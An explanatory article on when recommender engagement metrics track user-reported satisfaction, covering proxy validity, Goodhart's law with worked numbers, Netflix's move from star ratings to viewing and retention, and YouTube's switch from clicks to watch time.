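# When recommender engagement metrics tracked user-reported satisfaction

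## What it means for engagement to track satisfaction

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see next from a stock too large to look through. Its uses include social media, news, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022). Most recommender systems learn from engagement, the log of what people do with the items they get, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and skips. Many platforms also use short surveys to ask some users whether a video or an article was satisfying or worth the time. A company can log engagement for everyone but gets survey answers from few, so it is important to know when engagement can substitute for those answers.

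### How a recommender chooses

Recommender systems usually choose what to show in four stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) bases its description of them on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same stages. First, automatic filters remove items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to roughly 500 that the user might like. This step has to use little compute, so it often runs a smaller and less accurate version of the model used in the next stage, the ranker. The ranker scores every candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, the system rearranges the top of the list, for instance to break up a run of posts by one author.

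The platform's goals enter through the score. Models trained on past behavior estimate how likely this user is to click on this item, like it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(share) + w₃ · Pr("not interested") + …

A weight can be negative if the action signals disapproval. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a share 10 and a tap on "not interested" −50. A post with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and a 0.1% chance of a "not interested" tap scores 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25. A more provocative post, with chances of 10%, 4% and 1%, scores 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0 and ranks below it. Without the negative term, the same predictions would rank the provocative post higher, 0.5 to 0.3.

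The code that the social network X released in 2026 for its For You feed still has this form. One large model predicts the probabilities of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of them. "Optimizing for engagement" means that engagement terms dominate the sum, though they don't have to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can learn to predict a survey answer much as it learns to predict a click. This predicted satisfaction can then be added to the score as another term.

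### What the measures measure

Engagement is measured for each item, such as a person watching a video for four minutes, while retention is measured for each person, by whether they come back or keep paying over a stated period. Reported satisfaction can be measured either way, since a survey may ask about one video or the whole service. Cunningham and colleagues separate these two kinds of survey, which is useful because someone can enjoy each video and still regret spending the evening watching them.

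None of the three is what a user would ultimately want more of. Retention comes closest to what a subscription business sells, but habit and forgotten direct debits also keep people subscribed. Engagement has a similar problem within a single session, which *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes with a small model. A user has a deliberate side, which wants to watch for a while and then stop, and an impulsive side, which decides item by item whether to go on. If the deliberate side has a 90% chance of wanting another item after each one, the wanted part of the session averages ten items. The impulsive side may then keep going anyway, using up the user's time. If users had no impulsive side, longer sessions would mean more benefit, and session length would be sensible to maximize. When impulse plays a part, a long session may mean that the items were good or merely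 that they were hard to stop watching, and the logged minutes can be the same in both cases.

### Three claims under one phrase

"Engagement tracks satisfaction" can mean three different things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

*Item-level agreement* means items with more engagement also get better survey answers. A platform can check this by comparing watch times with star ratings across many viewings. *Agreement across users* means people who engage more also report more satisfaction. *Experiment-level agreement* means system changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction.

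The experiments are A/B tests, in which the platform randomly assigns users to the current system or a changed one and compares the two groups' averages. Because assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would explain is an effect of the change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop with 15 platforms and 4 universities that services with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most of them lasting between three days and three months. Each test provides one pair of numbers for measuring experiment-level agreement, the change's effect on engagement and its effect on satisfaction. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) defines a proxy's quality at this level as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term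 outcome.

Optimizing engagement means repeatedly changing the system in whatever way raises engagement. Whether this helps users depends on the effects of those changes, and only experiment-level agreement describes those effects. The other two types of agreement describe how engagement and satisfaction are related while the system stays the same.

The gap is easiest to see across users. Sigerson and colleagues note that people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it months from now, without the first causing the second. Satisfaction could behave the same way. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe the problem with two equations in which a hidden user trait affects both the proxy and the outcome. In a made-up example, suppose each extra unit of watching lowers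 satisfaction by 0.1 and each unit of free time raises it by 0.5. Suppose also that each unit of free time adds one unit of watching, and that free time accounts for half the variation in watching. Across users, satisfaction then rises by 0.15 for each extra unit watched (−0.1 plus half of 0.5). An analyst who saw only that slope would recommend more watching, which would lower satisfaction.

Medicine has had this problem for longer, because drug trials often measure an early sign in place of survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer example based on 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients. The early sign was that no tumor remained after drug treatment. Patients who reached it had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of those who didn't (a hazard ratio of 0.44), which is a strong association. Yet across the trials, a treatment's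 effect on the early sign explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on the later outcome. Another early measure, time without disease, did better in a different group of breast cancer patients. Its correlation with survival was 0.90 between patients, and treatment effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on survival across trials. The two kinds of agreement can occur together, but a strong association between patients doesn't establish that treatment effects will also agree across trials.

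Two of Buyse and colleagues' explanations apply directly to recommenders. A third factor, such as free time, may move both measures. Or the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, as when a toxic drug shrinks the tumor but harms the patient. A feed that gets people to watch more by making it harder to stop would be an example of the second. In the extreme case, called the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that suppressed irregular rhythms, which are a sign of danger, but raised the risk of cardiac death.

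If an analyst estimates an experiment's effects on engagement and satisfaction from the same users, a test group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will show more of both, whatever the change did. Across many such experiments, the two estimates will be positively correlated even if no change had any effect. Splitting each experiment's users at random into two halves, and estimating one effect from each half, removes this shared error. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, did this for 262 past experiments and 69 candidate proxies for a slow business metric. The paper distinguishes agreement across customers from agreement across experiments, and cites clickbait as the standard worry. Customers who click more also tend to buy more, but a clickbait change raises clicks and lowers purchases. In this archive, though, the proxies most closely linked to the business metric across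 customers also tended to be the ones that moved with it across experiments (a rank correlation of 0.65). Agreement across users is therefore some guide to which metrics are worth examining.

When few users answer a survey, a test measures effects on satisfaction less precisely than effects on engagement. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so if one user in a thousand responds, the error in a satisfaction effect is about 32 times what it would be if everyone did. Past agreement between two metrics is also evidence only for the kinds of change that were tested. One participant in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues described "metric gaming", in which a team learns from past experiments that activity at 7 days correlates with activity at 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The old relationship no longer applies after that change.

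### Goodhart's law with numbers

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and the idea to Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse once policymakers rely on them. They model a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and we can model watch time the same way.

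Let W be the time a viewer spends on a video, counted as a deviation from the average. Split it into V, the part that reflects value to the viewer, and C, the part that reflects pull: a cliffhanger, say, or an answer that the title promises and the video holds back until the end. Then W = V + C. If V and C are jointly normal with mean zero, the value to expect from a video with watch time W is

E[V | W] = W · (Var V + Cov(V, C)) / Var W, where Var W = Var V + Var C + 2 Cov(V, C).

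The fraction is the slope of a regression of value on watch time. Suppose first that pull is independent of value and that both have variance 1. The slope is then 1/2, so on average half of any gain in watch time is value. The top 1% of videos by watch time average about 3.8 units above the mean, and about 1.9 of those units are value. Watch time overstates how valuable these videos are, but users still benefit when a ranker picks them.

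Suppose instead that pull has a standard deviation of 2, value has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.75, as might happen if the makers of empty videos worked hardest to hook viewers. The covariance is −1.5, the variance of watch time is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and the slope is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, so more watch time now predicts less value. The top 1% by watch time average 3.8 units more watch time than the mean, but their value averages about 0.9 below the mean.

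Watch time follows the same bell curve, with variance 2, in both cases, so we couldn't tell them apart from watch-time data alone, however much we had. We would need some other measurement of V, and a survey is the obvious candidate.

The slope turns negative only if the covariance is more negative than −Var V. Since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size, this requires pull to vary more than value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, assume the opposite and prove that, in that case, pushing a normally distributed measure ever higher keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between the two approaches zero among the top scorers. Whether engagement is a safe target therefore depends partly on how much the available videos differ in pull compared with how much they differ in value.

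It also depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the discrepancy takes extreme values much more often than the goal does, the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative among the top scorers, even when the discrepancy and the goal are independent. Their rough rule for such cases is that with an overall correlation of 0.9, it is unsafe to select a smaller group than the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. A ranker that shows ten of 500 candidates selects the top 2%, which is a smaller share than either limit allows.

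The same equation shows how item-level agreement can stay the same after a change that hurts users. In the first world, watch time and value have a correlation of 0.71 across videos. If the platform starts the next video automatically, this might add 1 to every video's pull and lower its value by 0.3, because viewers now get some videos they would not have chosen. Since the shift is the same for every video, the correlation stays at 0.71. An analyst who compared watch times with ratings before and after would see no change in how well they agree, but an A/B test would show watch time up by 0.7 and value down by 0.3.

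### The survey answer is a proxy too

No database records V, so in practice survey answers take its place, but they are imperfect. Answers depend on memory if people are asked the next day, and on mood if they are asked as soon as a video ends. They also depend on wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can draw significantly different answers, and that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets a low bar, so the answers barely distinguish good content from very good content. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who swipe them away (nonresponse bias), though platforms can partly correct for this.

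Even an honest answer from a typical user reflects only how that user felt about that item at that time. Stray and colleagues observe that entertaining content may satisfy a short-term need where more informative content would bring a longer-term benefit. A rating given seconds after a video ends is poorly suited to measuring that difference.

Some of these errors would only make engagement and survey answers appear to agree less than they do, but others could create false agreement. For example, if the suspense that keeps a viewer watching also raises the rating they give a moment later, watch time and the rating share part of C and will rise together whether or not V does. A platform that trains its ranker on predicted satisfaction also makes the rating a target. The equation then applies with the rating in place of watch time, and C becomes whatever raises the rating without raising V.

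## Netflix moves from star ratings to viewing and retention, 2006 to 2017

Netflix began by optimizing for what its customers said they liked. From 2000, when it rented out DVDs by mail, its recommender, Cinematch, used members' star ratings to predict how much each of them would like other films. The company hoped that good recommendations would keep people subscribed. Retention takes years to shift, so managers watched a faster proxy, the share of new members who rated at least 50 films in their first two months. Gibson Biddle, a former Netflix vice-president, describes this proxy in *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization* (2021). The theory was that people would rate that many films only if they valued the recommendations they got in return. The proxy counted good and bad ratings alike, so it was already a measure of engagement. According to Biddle, Netflix took more than a decade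 to show that personalization improved retention.

### A contest to predict ratings

On October 2, 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, explain how the contest worked. Contestants received 100 million ratings that 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,000 films. Netflix held back another 3 million recent ratings, which the teams had to predict, and scored each entry by its root mean squared error:

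RMSE = √( average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

RMSE squares each error, so one prediction that misses by two stars adds as much to the total as four that miss by one. Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave an RMSE of 1.054, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), and Cinematch scored 0.951 on the same data. A 10% improvement on Cinematch meant reaching about 0.86, so the teams were competing to reduce the typical error by roughly a tenth of a star.

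Bell and his AT&T colleagues combined two main approaches. One predicted a viewer's rating of a film from that viewer's ratings of similar films. The other placed every film and viewer on 20 to 40 scales, such as comedy versus drama, that an algorithm derived from the ratings. It then multiplied the film's position on each scale by the viewer's and added up the results to predict the rating. The team improved accuracy by also considering which films a person had rated, regardless of how many stars they gave. Someone who has rated many fantasy films will probably like *The Lord of the Rings*, even if those ratings were fairly low. So even in a contest to predict ratings, what people had chosen to watch helped predict what they would like.

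The AT&T team won the first annual prize with an improvement of 8.43%, using 107 sets of predictions. Netflix adopted the two best methods behind that entry, according to Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013), an account from inside the company. The AT&T team later merged with two rivals, and the combined team passed 10% in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. Netflix's engineers tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of deploying them. Natural variation in ratings also limits how well any system can predict them, and Amatriain notes that the 10% target was fairly close to that limit.

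### Why lower rating error stopped being the goal

Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that, with DVDs, a star rating had been the main sign that a member had watched a film at all. A disc might lie around unwatched for weeks. Liedtke (2012) reported in *Key to Netflix's future* that streaming, which Netflix introduced in 2007, let the company log what people played, when they played it and whether they watched to the end. Members also had less reason to give ratings. Amatriain told Wired in 2013 that choosing a DVD had meant committing to a film days ahead, whereas someone who dislikes a streamed film switches to another and sees little benefit in rating it.

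But Netflix would have had to look beyond RMSE even if everyone had kept on rating. A system with a low RMSE predicts well what people will think of a film once they have watched it. A home page has to offer films that they will want to start tonight. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, warned that ranking by predicted rating alone can favor titles that are too niche or unfamiliar, and can leave out titles that a member would want to watch but might not rate highly. Their simplest remedy was to add popularity to the score:

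score(u, v) = w₁ · p(v) + w₂ · r(u, v) + b

Here p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating that the system predicts user u would give it, and b is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that popularity runs from 0 to 1, w₁ is 2, w₂ is 1 and b is 0. A documentary with a predicted rating of 4.6 and a popularity of 0.1 scores 4.8. A comedy with a predicted rating of 3.4 and a popularity of 0.9 scores 5.2, so it ranks higher. A learning algorithm sets the weights from past data. If the data are records of what people played, the algorithm gives weight to predicted ratings only to the extent that they help predict plays.

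Netflix's staff also came to doubt that ratings showed what people wanted to watch. Gomez-Uribe told Wired that people rate *Schindler's List* highly but may not want to watch such a film after a long day at work. Amatriain called many of the ratings "aspirational".

Outside research has found evidence of a gap between what people plan to watch and what they get around to. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, significantly longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films.

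Netflix took the gap between ratings and viewing as a reason to rely on viewing. This makes sense if ratings are aspirational, or if they measure how good a film is rather than how well it suits a tired viewer. But the gap would look the same if people chose comedies on impulse and would have been happier with documentaries. Comparing ratings with viewing can't show which explanation is right, so Netflix needed a third measure and used retention.

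### How Netflix tested a change

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe Netflix A/B tests that typically ran for two to six months, far longer than tests of click rates at many other companies. A typical test compared the current algorithm with 5 to 10 variants, each given to its own group of members, called a cell. Analysts compared how much members in each cell used the part of the product that had changed, how many hours they streamed overall, and how many kept their subscriptions.

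Test results sometimes went against what people thought they wanted. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. The list that leaned more on popular titles did better in the test, although people often think the list with closer matches, including the original British series, is better.

Retention was hard to measure because few people canceled. Monthly losses were in the low single digits, as a percentage of members. If each cell has n members and a share p of them stay, the smallest difference in retention that counts as statistically significant is about

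1.96 · √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

When half the members stay, detecting a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2 million members per cell. When 98% stay, it takes only about 150,000, but 0.1 points is then a twentieth of all cancellations, which is a lot for one change to an algorithm. These sizes are optimistic because a true effect exactly at the threshold would pass the test only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many members.

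Netflix preferred to test on new members, because existing members might react to the novelty of a change rather than its quality. But there were fewer new members, and their first month was free, so analysts couldn't measure retention accurately until a month after the last of them had joined.

Viewing time was easier to work with, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had observed that improving it was "strongly correlated with improving retention". They had seen the results of many tests, and their claim is that the two metrics tended to improve together across experiments. But they don't publish a correlation coefficient or the number of tests behind it. They also don't say whether they estimated the two effects from separate groups of users, so shared random error may have inflated the correlation.

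When a test raised retention but not viewing, Netflix suspected chance and reran the test. Netflix reported that the gain usually disappeared, and that gains accompanied by more viewing held up better. This gives some support for a link between viewing and retention, though a small but real gain in retention would also fail to appear in many reruns.

Each year, several of the changes Netflix tested clearly raised both viewing and retention, but a larger number raised viewing without a detectable effect on retention. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the extra viewing may not have made people more likely to stay. A company that adopts such changes is trusting that the correlation between viewing and retention in earlier tests still holds.

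Hours viewed are also a crude measure of a recommendation's value. One recommendation might lead to a two-hour film and another to a series with 60 hour-long episodes, so the series would count 30 times as much. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt thought this gave far too much credit to long series, while counting the different titles people discovered might give too much to films.

Recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest. Viewing would not necessarily have fallen by 80% without them, since people would often have found something else to watch. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes later research that used random variations in the home page to estimate how much viewing each title adds. In the researchers' model, Netflix's recommender did better than alternatives such as random suggestions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt put the value of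 personalization and recommendations at more than $1 billion a year, because fewer members canceled and Netflix had fewer to replace.

### Why a monthly fee matters

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt based their case for aiming at retention on Netflix's revenue, which at the time came entirely from monthly fees, and on how easily members could cancel. A better recommender could therefore raise revenue only by getting more people to join, stay or come back, which they are more likely to do if the service is worth more to them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concluded that maximizing revenue through product changes was "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got from the service.

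Advertising creates a different incentive from subscriptions. If a viewer lets another hour of video run out of inertia, a service that shows ads earns more that evening even if the viewer regrets it, while a subscription service gains only if the extra hour makes the viewer more likely to keep paying. Boykis (2019), in *Big Recsys Redux*, blames the problems with YouTube's recommendations on its business model and its pursuit of advertising money. The two incentives differ in degree, since a service that shows ads also loses money when annoyed users leave for good.

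Retention depends on many things besides satisfaction with the recommendations. Netflix raised some US prices by as much as 60% in 2011, and Liedtke reported a consumer backlash. Its streaming catalog also had only an estimated 60,000 titles, compared with 140,000 on DVD. One subscriber told Liedtke that some recommendations were "completely off the mark", but stayed because she and her husband found something to watch 80% of the time. Some subscribers leave without deciding to, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt attributed much of the monthly loss to failed payments. In a shared household, the person who decides whether to keep paying may not be the one who watches most.

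An A/B test rules out price and catalog as explanations for a difference in retention, because both groups pay the same prices and have the same catalog. Habit is harder to rule out, because a change to the recommender can itself strengthen a habit. Retention also changes only when members stay or leave, so the test shows no loss if devoted members become a little less happy but keep paying. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt expected happier members to bring in others by word of mouth, but their tests couldn't measure this effect, and they called their estimates of it from comparing countries "quite unreliable".

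Netflix researchers continued to use retention as a stand-in for satisfaction. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) name long-term satisfaction as the goal and describe it as "tightly coupled" to whether a member stays. They infer this from the subscription model and give no survey results to support it.

Steck and colleagues were more worried about short-term proxies such as clicks and plays. Some of their deep-learning models predicted past behavior much better than older models, but the advantage sometimes disappeared in A/B tests, and in rare cases the new models did worse. They suggest that plays may track long-term satisfaction only within a certain range. A stronger model may find recommendations outside that range that a weaker model trained on the same target would miss. Netflix later looked for short-term measures that would predict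 retention better.

### From stars to thumbs

In April 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix said the main reason was confusion. Stars on shopping and review sites usually show an average of everyone's ratings, so many members didn't realize that Netflix used theirs to personalize recommendations. The stars Netflix displayed beside a title had also been a personalized prediction, and it replaced them with a "% Match" score. In tests, members gave three times as many ratings with thumbs as with stars.

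Todd Yellin, then vice-president of product, gave journalists a second reason. Netflix had collected over 10 billion star ratings but had come to see them as less useful than members' behavior. Variety reported that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. In Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), Yellin compared a documentary about unrest in Ukraine with the latest Adam Sandler film.

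If Yellin was right, users' ratings of individual titles matched their viewing poorly. But frequent viewing doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. Someone might watch ten comedies and one documentary in a month and still value the documentary most.

The 200% increase also measures only the number of responses, and more responses don't necessarily mean better recommendations or happier members. According to Netflix's current help page, the recommender still uses thumbs, along with what people watch, for how long and whether they finish it. But a member who likes both of Yellin's films now gives each the same thumbs-up, so the ratings no longer record which they thought was better.

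## YouTube replaces clicks with watch time, 2011 to 2016

Unlike Netflix, YouTube could not compare its proxies with subscription cancellations, because it was free to watch and funded by advertising. In 2011 it measured success mainly by the number of views, each of which began with a click. Within about a year, its engineers concluded that clicks were a poor guide to what people got from the site and changed its recommendations to favor watch time.

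### Why clicks failed

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which is based on an interview with Goodrow, the team was then using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views surged. This seemed like a success until the engineers studied user behavior and found that people often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones.

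Goodrow gave an example in a 2021 post on YouTube's official blog. Someone searches for highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it has footage, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries a video from the "Up Next" panel and finds another fan talking. This goes on until the system recommends a video with the footage.

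If a viewer opened four wrong videos before the right one, the log recorded five views. A recommender that offered the right video first would have produced only one. So a system that maximized views was rewarded for making people search longer, and better recommendations could lower the view count.

People click before they have seen any of the video, so a click reflects only what they expect from the title, the thumbnail and past experience. Creators can make the title and thumbnail more enticing without improving the video, and some made a living this way. Goodrow told Business Insider about a creator who called after YouTube switched to watch time to complain that he had quit his job to make these videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

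### The argument inside YouTube

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, other things being equal, YouTube should aim to increase the time people spent watching. *Stretch*, a chapter by Susan Wojcicki and Goodrow in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), describes the dispute that followed. Wojcicki became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, so the account of 2011 is Goodrow's.

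Colleagues at Google Search objected to the change. Google had designed Search to send people to another site as quickly as possible, so trying to keep people around seemed close to heresy to them. Creators and users also judged videos by their view counts, which the change would reduce. YouTube showed ads only before videos started, so fewer starts would reduce revenue, at least at first.

Goodrow answered with a made-up case in which a user searches for how to tie a bow tie and YouTube has two videos. One takes a minute and teaches the knot precisely. The other lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not leave the viewer able to tie a bow tie. The Search engineers wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one first because he thought YouTube's job was to keep people engaged. Anyone who only wanted the knot could still pick the short video. "By definition",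 he argued, people are happier watching seven minutes of the long video, or even two, than all of the short one.

That is a much stronger claim than the Wimbledon example supports. A tennis fan who leaves after a few seconds probably hasn't found what they wanted, but someone who leaves after one minute because they have tied their bow tie got what they came for. And if longer viewing makes people happier by definition, no evidence could show that it doesn't.

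### What happened in March 2012

Goodrow won the argument after six months, and YouTube launched the new recommendations on March 15, 2012. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Business Insider reports that Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people as ever were visiting the site and watch time was rising significantly.

The fall in views fits his diagnosis, because a system that stops recommending misleading videos should produce fewer clicks. But views would probably have fallen whatever the new target was, since the old system had been maximizing them. The rise in watch time is also unsurprising, since the new system optimized for it. Steady visits are better evidence, because neither system optimized for them directly. They suggest that the change didn't drive people away in the short run, though they don't show that viewers were more satisfied.

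In August 2012 YouTube explained the change to creators in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It treated more watching as a sign that viewers were "happier with the content they've found", and offered longer average views as solid evidence that the recommendations had become more engaging. But the average view can get longer without people watching more. If views fall by 20% and total watch time stays the same, the average rises by 25% (1 divided by 0.8). Business Insider cites a report in AdWeek that average watch time had reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. Part of that increase may come from very short views disappearing, and part may predate the March change.

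YouTube presumably ran A/B tests before the launch, but the figures YouTube and Goodrow have given compare the site before and after it. Other things may have changed at the same time, although a 20% drop in one day is hard to attribute to anything but the launch.

YouTube also explained in the August post that the system favored videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. A short video could therefore do well if it led to more viewing. YouTube had heard from creators who were already adapting to the new target, some by shortening their videos so that more people would reach the end and others by padding them to collect more minutes. It warned that both tactics might backfire.

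### How a ranker learns to predict watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a later version of the system, in which one neural network generates candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranker scores each candidate by roughly how many seconds of viewing YouTube can expect per impression, which is one showing of the video's title and thumbnail to a user.

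Most impressions lead to no click and so to zero seconds of viewing, while a few lead to an hour or more. Those rare long viewings can distort a model that predicts seconds directly by minimizing squared error. Covington and colleagues instead used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting whether something will happen, and weighted each clicked impression in training by the number of seconds the user watched. Impressions without a click have a weight of one, so a click followed by 200 seconds of viewing counts 200 times as much.

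Take a group of N impressions that look identical to the model, of which k led to clicks, and let T₁ to Tₖ be the watch times after those clicks. The model has to choose one probability p for the whole group. Training picks the p that maximizes

(T₁ + … + Tₖ) · log p + (N − k) · log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds that the model learns:

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

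The average watch time per impression is the same sum divided by N. The two are nearly equal when few impressions lead to clicks, because N − k is then close to N.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks and 4,000 seconds of viewing. The learned odds are 4,000/980, or 4.08, about 2% above the true average of 4.0 seconds per impression. Without weighting clicks by watch time, the odds would be 20/980, or about 0.02, and would reflect only how often people click. In use, the network outputs a number x for each candidate video, and the ranker uses eˣ, which equals the odds, as its estimate of watch time.

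The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If half of all impressions led to a click, the estimate would be twice the true average. In a feed where videos play automatically, nearly every impression could count as a click, so the number of unclicked impressions, N − k, would approach zero and the odds would no longer be a useful estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method handles the Wimbledon problem. Suppose the video of a fan talking gets 100 clicks per 1,000 impressions because of its misleading title, and people leave after an average of 10 seconds. The match footage gets 40 clicks per 1,000 impressions, and people watch for an average of 200 seconds. A ranker trained on clicks puts the fan video first because its click rate is 10%, compared with 4% for the footage. The weighted version divides the total seconds watched by the number of impressions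 without a click, so the fan video scores 1,000/900, or about 1.1, and the footage scores 8,000/960, or about 8.3.

The bow-tie videos show how ranking by watch time can favor a video that viewers abandon. Suppose each gets 50 clicks per 1,000 impressions. Everyone who clicks on the short video watches the whole minute, so its score is 3,000 seconds of watch time divided by 950 unclicked impressions, or about 3.2. People who click on the long one give up after two of its ten minutes, so its score is 6,000/950, or about 6.3, which is twice as high. The ranker has learned its target correctly in both examples, but the higher-scoring video is clearly better for the viewer only in the tennis example.

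Covington and colleagues, like Goodrow, argue that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. They say watch time captures engagement better. To compare versions of the ranker on past data, they measured how much watch time each would have put in the wrong order. They also used live A/B tests to adjust the final ranking formula, which was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. Judging the ranker by watch time, which it was trained to predict, is a sound way to test how well it predicts watch time, but not whether watch time was the right quantity to predict.

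### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. Wojcicki and Goodrow describe this as a tenfold increase, or about 78% growth a year for four years. Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of the company, made it sound more reachable by pointing out that a billion hours was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television. The Information reported that managers told employees the target mattered more than other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

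Most of the staff thought the target was impossible, according to Wojcicki, who was then running Google's advertising business. She supported it because she thought such a clear, measurable goal would energize people. Goodrow, who had promised to resign if YouTube missed the deadline, also thought it mattered that there was only one goal. He writes that if Wojcicki had added three others of equal weight when she took over YouTube in 2014, the company would have been distracted and missed the deadline.

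Wojcicki writes that the watch-time target had become "a religion at YouTube" and that such a black-and-white goal could do harm if nobody managed it properly. She also points out that total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each one spends. YouTube was doing well at getting existing viewers to watch more, which she considered the easier part. Its research suggested that it had far more room to grow by attracting new viewers than by "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

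This distinction also matters for satisfaction. People who start using a free service and keep coming back have at least chosen it over other ways to spend their time, but extra hours from someone who already watches every day may only mean that the feed has become harder to leave. The billion-hour target counted both kinds of growth equally.

Goodrow writes that once the target was in place, the company never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time. In 2016 his engineers looked for changes that raised it by as little as 0.2%, and they found around 150 small improvements. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%. YouTube passed a billion hours of watch time a day that fall, ahead of schedule.

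If YouTube had measured and published how each of those 150 changes affected satisfaction as well as watch time, the results could have been good evidence of whether the two moved together in experiments. But with so few survey answers, a test that could detect a 0.2% gain in watch time might miss a similar loss of satisfaction. A company that adopts many such changes could make viewers noticeably less happy without any single test detecting it.

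YouTube sometimes accepted less watch time. Its leaders decided to stop recommending tabloid-style videos, such as "World's Worst Parents," which had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down half a percent. They kept the policy because they thought it was better for viewers, and after three months watch time was higher than before. Goodrow's 2021 post, apparently about the same change, puts the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits.

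This is the most informative result that YouTube has released about the years when it optimized for watch time. A three-week test judged on watch time alone would have rejected a change that raised watch time over three months. Wojcicki and Goodrow attribute the increase to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find. They may well be right, but they support this explanation only with watch-time figures, and it is a single example that they chose to share.

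### The target in court

In February 2026 a lawyer questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour target before a jury in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at age six, blamed YouTube and Meta for harming her mental health. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Goodrow defended watch time as a measure of value to users. *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (Channels TV, 2026) quotes him telling the jury that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time". He added that YouTube would see endless scrolling as a failure, because people want to quickly find something to watch.

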